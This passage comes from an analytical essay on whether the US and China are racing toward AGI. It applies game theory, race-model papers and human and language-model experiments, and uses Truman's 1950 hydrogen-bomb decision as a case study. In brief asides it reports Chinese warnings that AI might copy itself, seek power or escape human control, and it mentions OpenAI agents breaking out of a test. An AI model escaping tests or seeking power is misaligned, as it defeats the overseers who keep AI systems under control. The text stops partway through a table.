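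Estimates can also be too low. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely, and American intelligence long underestimated the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found in 1974 that most American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had been too low, perhaps because analysts had overcorrected after the missile gap. Caution, secrecy and self-interest push estimates upward, but we can't infer from this which way any particular estimate is wrong.

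### China's aims in AI

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. According to Transformer, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI used widely at home in ways they can monitor and steer. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) adds that Beijing wants cheap models that people abroad can download and run. This is close to the strategy Ding would recommend, which is to get ahead by using a technology more widely.

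Chinese officials still want to develop AI quickly. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's theory journal, Yu, who heads a state research academy, repeats President Xi Jinping's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. In July Xi said that AI should develop both fast and steadily. Qiushi's commentary on his speech, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), explained that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability.

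A country's spending is better evidence of whether it is racing than its leaders' speeches. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI would need. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, had raised a total of about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan reports in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that the four biggest American data centre builders had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 and have since raised that figure. He thinks Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and robots.

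Other analysts see more ambition in the same system. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects firms like Alibaba and ByteDance to deploy any breakthrough on a large scale. On this view, adoption and AGI are not alternatives. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project that a state institute, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced in 2021 to build a platform for general AI. Its designers want AI to learn by acting in the physical world, and they plan to extend the approach nationwide. Anyone looking only for enormous data centres could easily miss a project like this.

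Chip shortages complicate the comparison, since a country without enough chips will spend less on computing whatever its aims. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a collection of essays in another Party journal, 红旗文稿, admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. It also argues that outside pressure could free China from the Western habit of piling up computing power. That may be a real preference or a way of making the best of a shortage.

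China's own restrictions on imports are more informative. Chan reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited purchases of them to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government desperate to reach AGI before America would presumably have bought every chip it could get. But the decision would also make sense if Beijing expected a long contest in which it couldn't rely on American suppliers. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, expected the five-year plan to direct massive support to the semiconductor industry.

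Several leaders of Chinese companies say they are aiming for AGI or beyond. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence. According to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Such talk also attracts investors, so it deserves the same caution as the statements of American lobbyists. But so many executives now say this that the old assurance that Chinese companies weren't interested in AGI looks wrong.

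Wanting AGI doesn't necessarily mean trying to get there first. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe, says they see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow the hard work American companies do on alignment and security. Following has worked well so far. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024 and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's secrets to know that the method was worth trying. However, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, China isn't close to automating AI research, the step many Americans expect to decide the race.

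Chinese officials have also become more open about the danger of losing control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this to a September 2024 safety framework, which said that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In November, 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), another article in the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and might threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language yet on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

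The article doesn't propose slowing down, and it complains about American export controls. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) described much the same combination in September, just after China's minister of state security had listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. Some Chinese scientists go further. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), a China Daily interview, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences says he wants safety to be the top priority. These warnings are evidence about China's payoffs, since a government that fears losing control has less to gain from racing while America holds back. They don't show that China would hold back if it expected America to race.

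Analysts disagree about whether this evidence shows that China is racing. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the race to AGI a powerful but misleading story, and Transformer broadly agrees. Thompson finds that experts are less sure of this than they used to be. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as racing. If holding back means halting work on advanced AI, p is close to 100%, because nothing in China's plans points to a halt. If racing means a state crash programme to reach superintelligence first, the evidence points to a low p, though a secret programme is possible. RAND's model uses a definition between these two, because its baseline pace counts as restraint, and much of what Chinese companies do may fit that.

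Anyone who wants America to stop has to answer the objection that China will carry on. The objection is weaker against a proposal that America only slow down, because evidence that China won't halt doesn't show that it would reject a slower pace. But a follower working at an ordinary pace can overtake a leader that slows down too much, so America would need to know how fast China was moving as well as what it intended.

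### What a better estimate is worth

Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier stag hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and the threshold is one third. The value of certainty in the table is how much a country would gain on average by learning its rival's choice before making its own.

| Chance that the rival races | Average payoff from holding back | Average payoff from racing | Value of certainty |
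|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

If new evidence lowers p from 90% to 30%, the advice changes from racing to holding back. At 30% the difference between the two options is small, so a government might reasonably hesitate, but it no longer has grounds to say it has no choice.

Knowing for certain whether the rival is racing is worth most near the threshold, where a country is most likely to choose wrongly. Above the threshold, that knowledge is worth (1 − p)(R − T), the chance that the rival is holding back multiplied by what the country would lose by racing. Below it, the value is p(P − S), the chance that the rival is racing multiplied by what the country would lose by holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same information is worth nothing for this decision, because the country would race whatever it learned.

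The value of imperfect intelligence depends on how often it would catch a rival that was racing in secret. Suppose a country starts with p at 50% and its spies never raise a false alarm. If they would detect a secret race 40% of the time, finding nothing lowers p only to 37.5%, which is still above one third, so the country would race whatever they reported. If they would detect it 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers p to about 17%, and the country should hold back. With these payoffs, a lack of evidence becomes a reason for restraint only when the spies would catch more than half of secret races. The U-2 flights covered too little of the Soviet Union for photographs without missiles to be reassuring, but the satellites covered enough. President Johnson said in 1967 that space photography had been worth ten times the cost of America's whole space programme because it showed how far off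 the country's guesses about Soviet missiles had been.

A Chinese crash programme in AI would probably need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity, and chips taken from other users. These would be hard to hide, so failing to find them should lower p considerably. But a better algorithm or a stolen model would leave much less to see, so a low estimate based on data centres could quickly become wrong if progress came to depend less on computing power.

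China also has to estimate how likely it is that the United States is racing, and American officials have made that easy by announcing that they are. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its action plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

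## Whether restraint changes what the rival does

A country that estimates p, the chance that its rival races, may also be able to change it. If the Chinese participant in Shanghai was right, American talk of dominance had raised p, and American restraint might have lowered it.

The argument that racing is dominant leaves this possibility out, because it compares racing with restraint while the rival's action stays fixed. Suppose instead that the rival races with chance a if the country races, and with chance b if the country holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, racing brings 4(1 − a) + 2a on average, which is 4 − 2a. Restraint brings 3 − 3b. Restraint is better when

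2a − 3b > 1.

If a is 0.95 and b is 0.20, restraint brings 2.4 and racing brings 2.1.

Only a very responsive rival meets this condition. Restraint must lower the rival's chance of racing by more than 50 percentage points, because a has to exceed 0.5 even if b is zero, and the gap between them has to widen as b rises. A stag hunt requires much less responsiveness. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, restraint is better whenever b is below (1 + a)/4. If a is 0.95, for example, b only has to be below about 0.49.

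### When the rival can't see the choice

Many game theorists would call this calculation a fallacy. Ken Binmore named one version of it the fallacy of the twins. If two governments choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice, neither choice can affect the other. The choices may still tend to match. Two governments that read the same research might both decide to race, and someone who studied many such pairs would find a high a and a low b. But a government that switched to restraint would change only its own decision. The rival would race with the same probability p either way, and with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, racing would be better by 1 + p.

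Some decision theorists still accept the reasoning when the two players are so alike that each can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, but Washington and Beijing are not that alike.

The objection holds for the game it describes, and RAND's basic model is a game of that kind, in which each country picks its pace once without knowing the other's choice. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out moves made at different times. Real AI programmes last for years, and governments revise them as they learn about each other, so one country's restraint can affect what its rival does if the rival notices in time and has a reason to respond.

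A rival that notices a country's restraint won't necessarily hold back too. If it has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and expects no later round, it races, because racing gets it 4 and holding back gets it 3. With stag hunt payoffs those numbers are reversed, so it holds back. In chicken, visible restraint does harm, because a rival that sees it will race, when it would have held back if the country had plainly been going to race.

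### Fear or ambition

Weapons that a country buys for its own protection often leave its neighbours less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it explains how states that want only security can end up in an arms race. Each side arms out of fear, sees the other arming, and takes that as proof that it was right to be afraid. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* recounts that Jervis called this the spiral model.

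Jervis contrasted this with a deterrence model, in which conflict starts because an ambitious state doubts that others will resist it. Concessions then invite further demands. Its proponents usually cite Munich in 1938, while people who worry about spirals cite the years before 1914. The two models give opposite advice because restraint calms a frightened rival, so b is well below a, but encourages an ambitious one, so b may be as high as a or higher.

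A government often can't tell which kind of rival it has. Jervis thought the security dilemma would ease if defence had the advantage over attack, or if states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can't invade its neighbour with a fortress, for example. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because a state can use the same data centre to design medicines or weapons, and a satellite photograph won't show which.

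Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that merely talking about a race is dangerous because it feeds insecurity and can start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country that races may convince its rival that it must race too or face domination. The rival may also conclude, wrongly, that joint restraint was never possible. They are more confident that racing changes a rival's beliefs about its incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves.

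The stag hunt shows how such a prophecy could fulfil itself. Suppose two countries will each race only if they put the chance that the other will race above a threshold of one third. Both put it at 25%, so both hold back. A belligerent speech in one country then raises the other's estimate to 40%, so the other starts to race. The first country sees this and races as well, and the speaker can now cite the rival's programme as proof that the speech was right. A speech can have this effect only when the rival's estimate is near its threshold. A government that already puts the chance at 90% won't change its plans because of a speech, and neither will one that would race whatever it expected.

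### First steps and costly signals

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse a spiral in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A country announces a small concession and carries it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It invites the rival to respond in kind but doesn't bargain over terms. The rival must be able to check that the step is real, and the country keeps enough weapons to retaliate if it has misjudged. If the rival reciprocates, the country takes a larger step next. If the rival takes advantage, the country responds firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position. Governments have tried first steps like this, such as pausing nuclear tests.

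A country risks less if it tries restraint in small steps. If full restraint against a racing rival loses it 2 points (P − S), and a step a tenth as large loses a tenth as much, the country risks 0.2 points.

But a step can be too small to persuade anyone, as the political scientist Andrew Kydd explained in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A rival may want only security, which gives it the stag hunt payoffs above, or it may want to expand, which gives it the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Being trusted raises either kind's payoff from 2, for a joint race, to 4, which the peaceful rival gets from joint restraint and the expansionist gets from racing alone. If a gesture takes half a point from either kind, both will make it, so making it doesn't show which kind the rival is. If it takes half a point from the peaceful rival and 2.5 from the expansionist, only the peaceful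 one will make it. Scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for attack might have this effect.

Real signals are less clear-cut. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is an expansionist, and that peaceful rivals would make a certain gesture 80% of the time and expansionists 20%. Seeing the gesture lowers the chance that the rival is an expansionist to 20%. If only expansionists race, p is also 20%, which is below the one-third threshold, so the country should hold back.

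Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, regardless of what its competitors did, resembles one of Osgood's first steps. But it was a weak signal to Beijing, because Amodei was also asking for tighter controls on chip exports to China, a request that an American determined to dominate would also have made.

### The threat of a later race

A rival that isn't frightened and would gladly exploit restraint may still hold back if it expects cheating to hurt it later. Abraham and colleagues model this by having the two countries choose a pace in each round until AGI arrives. Let n (p in their paper) be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. Until it does, each country gains something each round from ordinary AI progress: C if both keep to the baseline pace, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone.

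They consider a strategy called a *grim trigger*. Both countries keep to the baseline pace, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. As before, A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, x is the slower country's chance of coming first, and c is the shared harm from acceleration. Restraint holds if

c + (n/(1 − n))(C − D) > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + n(F − D).

The left side is how much better lasting restraint is than a lasting race, and the right side is the value of a one-round head start in that race.

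This example uses the numbers that made the one-off game a prisoner's dilemma: A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1. For simplicity, it sets C, D and F equal, so that ordinary progress is worth the same at either pace. The condition then becomes 1 > 2(1 − n), so restraint can last if AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in a round. At 10%, a country that cheats gains 0.2 on average from the head start and loses 1 from the race that follows. At 60%, the head start is worth 1.2, which is more than the loss, so cheating is the better choice.

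A round is in effect the time a rival needs to discover the cheating and respond. The threat therefore works best when AGI is far away and detection is quick. It also depends on nobody knowing when the game will end. If the last round were known, both countries would race in it because no punishment could follow. They would then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the start. The same reasoning applies if both countries can foresee a time when AGI will be too close for the threat to work. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the chance of AGI arriving stays constant, though they acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates.

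The threat is believable, because racing is the best response to a racing rival. But a grim trigger is permanent, so if one country wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, both race until the end.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Amodei proposed slowing down until safety work could keep up, which a choice between two fixed paces can't represent very well. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published less than two weeks later, models almost exactly that. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each firm's capability accumulates over time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits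 can strike at any time. The risk per unit of time, called the *hazard*, stays level or grows with the distance above the threshold.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of capability it adds, and shrinks at a smaller rate β for each unit its rival adds, so when the firms advance together, both profits grow at α − β per unit. The firms *pace* when both advance at speed g, the speed at which safety advances, and run no risk. If one firm is ahead, it waits for the other to catch up.

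Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard h. This is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, possibly rising, one does. Two cutoffs then determine what can happen:

| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing is stable |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable and racing is not |

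The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together instead of pacing. If the hazard is below that cutoff, both firms prefer both racing to both pacing, and the game is a deadlock. Between the cutoffs, they prefer both pacing, but each still does better by racing if its rival will race regardless, as in a stag hunt.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm slightly ahead of a relentless rival. Only the leader's capability creates danger, so the leader can remove the danger for a while by slowing to the pace of safety, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. Once the hazard exceeds that amount, even a short slowdown is worthwhile. In the blog post's model and in RAND's, by contrast, holding back against a rival certain to race was not worthwhile at any level of danger short of certain doom.

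In the numerical example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, so firms care much more about profits now than later. Suppose the firms start level at the safety threshold, each earning 1 per unit of time. If both pace, profits grow at 0.5 and are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 in total. If both race, profits grow at 1 but face the hazard, and are worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345. Both firms do about 16% better when both pace, but either outcome can last.

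When one firm starts slightly ahead, whether it should slow down depends on what its rival does after catching up. If the leader slows down and the rival stops racing once it catches up, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gains only a short safe interval and loses its lead. It then gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once.

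T does not appear in these conditions because each firm sees the other's progress immediately. A firm that starts racing gains no worthwhile lead before its rival races too, so its choice is between joint pacing and a joint race. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, for hazards that stay below the upper cutoff, permanent joint pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to a permanent joint race.

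Faster safety research helps, because pacing then gives up less growth. If g rises to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 is far above both. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, and a race can remain stable however close g is to 1. Starting early also matters, because if capability is already far beyond the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up gives up so much growth, and leaves the firms in danger for so long, that they keep racing.

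The players in the model are firms that maximise profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may extend to competition between the United States and China, but they don't model it. A firm in the model loses only its profits in a disaster, so a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would find pacing easier to accept. But the model also assumes that profits change smoothly with capability, which means no lead is decisive, so a government that expects to lose everything by falling a few months behind will find little reassurance in it.

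### How long cheating can stay hidden

AI companies usually have stronger models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a *detection lag*, a fixed time between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead, and keeps it after the rival finds out and starts to race.

With a constant hazard and the other numbers from the example, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive.

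| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.4 | Pacing impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.4 | No limit |

The units of time are arbitrary, so 0.61 can't be read as a number of months. When the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a short lag in detecting cheating makes pacing fail. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that cheated for 0.61 units would have a lead of about 0.3 in capability when its rival found out, and would earn about 36% more than if the rival had kept level. Outside evaluators who tracked unreleased models would shorten the lag.

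The model assumes that a hidden system does no harm until its release. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test are evidence against that assumption. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, a country that cheats by racing in secret puts itself at risk sooner, which should make cheating less attractive.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop only once and permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology stayed fixed, because each knows that the other will follow. If detection is slow, the first firm to stop must wait while its rival keeps gaining on it and the danger keeps growing. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

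That paper also considers trust. Each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. In a version where the danger is great enough for both to want to stop at once, two rational firms with too little trust always race to disaster. With moderate trust they may stop immediately or race for ever, and with high trust an endless race becomes very unlikely. Better detection doesn't always help, because it also makes it less risky to wait for the other side to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can keep both firms racing when they would otherwise have stopped at once, though further improvement leads them to stop at once again.

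### How people and language models play

All these models assume players who calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment with real people, who were recruited online and paired as rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

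Unsafe play earned more in every round, but the main incentive was a prize of 100 for finishing ahead. The winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted a difference between the two higher levels but found none. Players' taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played either.

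The rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. At the average rate of unsafe play, that means a probability of roughly 67% after an unsafe move and 46% after a safe one. This is a noticeable response, but if those figures were a and b in the prisoner's dilemma at the start, 2a − 3b would be about zero, well short of the 1 that restraint requires. A single safe move in a game differs from a national policy of restraint, however, and a longer run of safe moves might have a larger effect.

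Even that may overstate the response. The researchers found the pattern while exploring the data, after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. They also ran an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, since two reckless players will make similar moves even if neither reacts to the other. In that analysis, the estimated effect of the rival's move was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

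The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played safely, players who were behind were more likely to turn to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After making an unsafe move themselves, players tended to be more likely to continue if they were ahead. In a simpler analysis, leaders tended to play slightly less safely overall.

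The researchers also simulated a population of players who imitate whichever strategies earn most. With a maximum risk of 10%, always playing unsafely did best. At 60%, the winning strategy was to play unsafely first and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90% it was to play safely first and then copy the rival. Conditional restraint therefore did well only when the personal risk was severe.

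Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was for people. The gap between the players better predicted GPT-5-nano's choices, and the level of risk better predicted those of two of the Gemini models.

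The models also responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive with a strong taste for risk, it played unsafely more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano played unsafely about 85% of the time in any position.

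It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its rate of unsafe play also varied from zero to about a third with the story they used to present the same game. A government that used language models to predict how a rival would respond to restraint could get different answers depending on which model it used and how it asked.

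## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950

In January 1950 President Truman had to decide whether to pursue a hydrogen bomb. He did not know whether Stalin was building one or how Stalin would respond to American restraint. The atomic bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to heat hydrogen until its atoms fuse, and its power has no natural upper limit because its makers can always add more fuel. American scientists called it the Super and expected it to be about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody yet knew how to make one work.

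### The argument over the Super

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Most American officials were astonished, although scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that Americans saw the test as a challenge they had to answer.

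On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort on the scale of the wartime atomic project. "That is the way to stay ahead," he wrote. His allies included the physicist Edward Teller, who had been promoting the hydrogen bomb since 1942. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes a letter of October 1945 in which Teller told Enrico Fermi that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". Teller was already arguing that the bomb was inevitable nearly four years before the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

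The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, whose chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They recommended producing more uranium and plutonium, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion to increase its efficiency. They also thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. But all eight hoped nobody would build it and advised against an all-out American effort.

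They disagreed about how firm the refusal should be. Six of them signed an annex by James Conant, the president of Harvard, which called for an unconditional commitment never to produce the Super. They feared it could become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped an American example would help limit war. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to tell the world so and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

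Conant's annex describes a country with Harmony payoffs, which is better off without the weapon whatever its rival does. Fermi's position was closer to a stag hunt. Galison and Bernstein report that he reluctantly accepted that America would have to build the Super if the Soviets did. The majority's objection depended partly on engineering, and the committee supported a promising design when it appeared in 1951. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, Bethe (1982) cites testimony that the members would never have opposed the weapon if they had seen that design in 1949.

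Both annexes answered the objection that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb anyway. Conant's group thought an American programme would not deter them. It also thought that if the Soviets ever used the weapon, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi agreed about retaliation and added that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test from outside the Soviet Union. An American aircraft had just done so, picking up debris from the August atomic test within a week.

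The committee therefore accepted that the Soviet Union might race but denied that coming second would be ruinous. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs in 1949 and nearly 1,200 by 1953, when the Soviet Union had perhaps 120. Those numbers support the committee's view of the danger of a Soviet attack, but they are weaker evidence against the fear of losing influence. Supporters of the Super said that giving it up would at best make America a second-class power. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, called sole Soviet possession "intolerable". The chemist Harold Urey was unhappy about the weapon but thought that deliberately losing the arms race would mean losing "our liberties", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011).

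### Seven minutes at the White House

The commissioners split three to two against the Super. Truman then asked for advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the weapon.

Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow an American example of restraint. "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" he asked Gordon Arneson, his assistant for atomic energy, who recalled the question in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither scientist ever gave solid reasons for hoping that Stalin would follow.

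Arneson summed up the arguments in a paper he later published in The Foreign Service Journal (1969). He wrote that the Soviets probably assumed the Americans were already working on the Super. They had also rearmed after the war while the United States was disbanding its armies, so he doubted that American weapons decisions drove theirs. But he conceded that a faster American programme might lead the Soviets to give theirs a higher priority, and that knowing the Americans had succeeded might help them succeed.

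He also considered delaying the programme to hold talks with Moscow. Negotiations would probably take at least a year and a half, and unless the Soviets stopped work too, the delay would make them more likely to get the weapon first. He expected the Soviets to reject inspections, and he thought an agreement without inspections would give too little assurance. He did not mention Fermi and Rabi's point that a test would reveal a breach.

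On 31 January Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal agreed to recommend going ahead and walked over to the White House. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" and everyone nodded. "In that case, we have no choice," he replied. "We'll go ahead."

This account is probably second hand. Bundy attributes it to Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, and thought Arneson had probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards. Arneson told the story again in the WGBH interview, with the same question and "We'll go ahead", but without the words "no choice". In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990), he used a similar phrase about himself and his colleagues, saying they had all felt there "really wasn't any choice". In his public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), Truman spoke only of defending the country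 and of continuing the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He may well have said he had no choice, but the phrase may also be a State Department summary of what he meant.

Truman reportedly asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon. A yes did not establish whether they would build it, or whether they would still do so if America refrained. In a paper that Truman found persuasive, the Joint Chiefs had asserted that American restraint would not prevent development elsewhere. Nobody at the meeting knew that the Soviets could build the weapon, since nobody knew that the Americans could. Arneson's paper put the odds that it was feasible at 50-50 or better.

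The discussion may not have mattered much. Truman had already told Acheson on 19 January that the Joint Chiefs' position made good sense, and Arneson believed he would have gone ahead whatever his advisers said. *Truman, Acheson, and the H-Bomb* (Bernstein, 1983) also treats the outcome as virtually inevitable, given the president's inclinations.

In *The H-Bomb Decision*, the political scientist Warner Schilling (1961) described Truman's January decision as an example of how to "decide without actually choosing". In his account, Truman took the smallest step that all his advisers could accept. He ordered work to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and left production and use for later. This kept the officials together, but it also let them avoid deciding how far the country should rely on such weapons. Arneson had warned that after a successful test the pressure to produce the Super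 would be "virtually irresistible". Truman approved an all-out programme, including plans for production, on 10 March, before any such test and less than six weeks after he had put off that choice.

Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but that his advisers should have offered him a third, which was to propose a ban on thermonuclear (fusion) tests. Neither side could be sure such a weapon would work without testing it, and each could detect the other's tests, so the ban would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil. Both sides could have continued their theoretical work. This was a more detailed version of Fermi and Rabi's idea. Nobody had asked them to elaborate on it, and they did not lobby for it.

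### York's alternative histories

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and Stalin had ignored the American example.

On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded the 10-megaton Mike, the first true superbomb. Later that month it tested King, a 500-kiloton fission bomb. On 12 August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that Americans called Joe 4, which yielded a few hundred kilotons and drew part of its energy from fusion. York did not count it as a superbomb, because it used a large amount of fission fuel to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. In March 1954 the Americans tested Bravo, a 15-megaton device that they could easily adapt for an aircraft. The Soviets tested their first superbomb in November 1955. York put its yield at a few megatons, and Russian sources later gave 1.6.

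In both of York's alternatives, the United States forgoes the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its fission bombs. The King test therefore still takes place by November 1952, and Joe 4 gives the Soviets no advantage when they test it the next summer. But Joe 4 alarms the Americans, who start a crash programme to build the Super. The Mike test came 33 months after Truman's actual decision, so if the work took about as long after Joe 4, the Americans would test a similar device in the spring of 1956. York thought it might go faster, because they would have three more years of theory, results from booster tests, and much better computers.

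| | Actual world | "Most probable" alternative | "Worst plausible" alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
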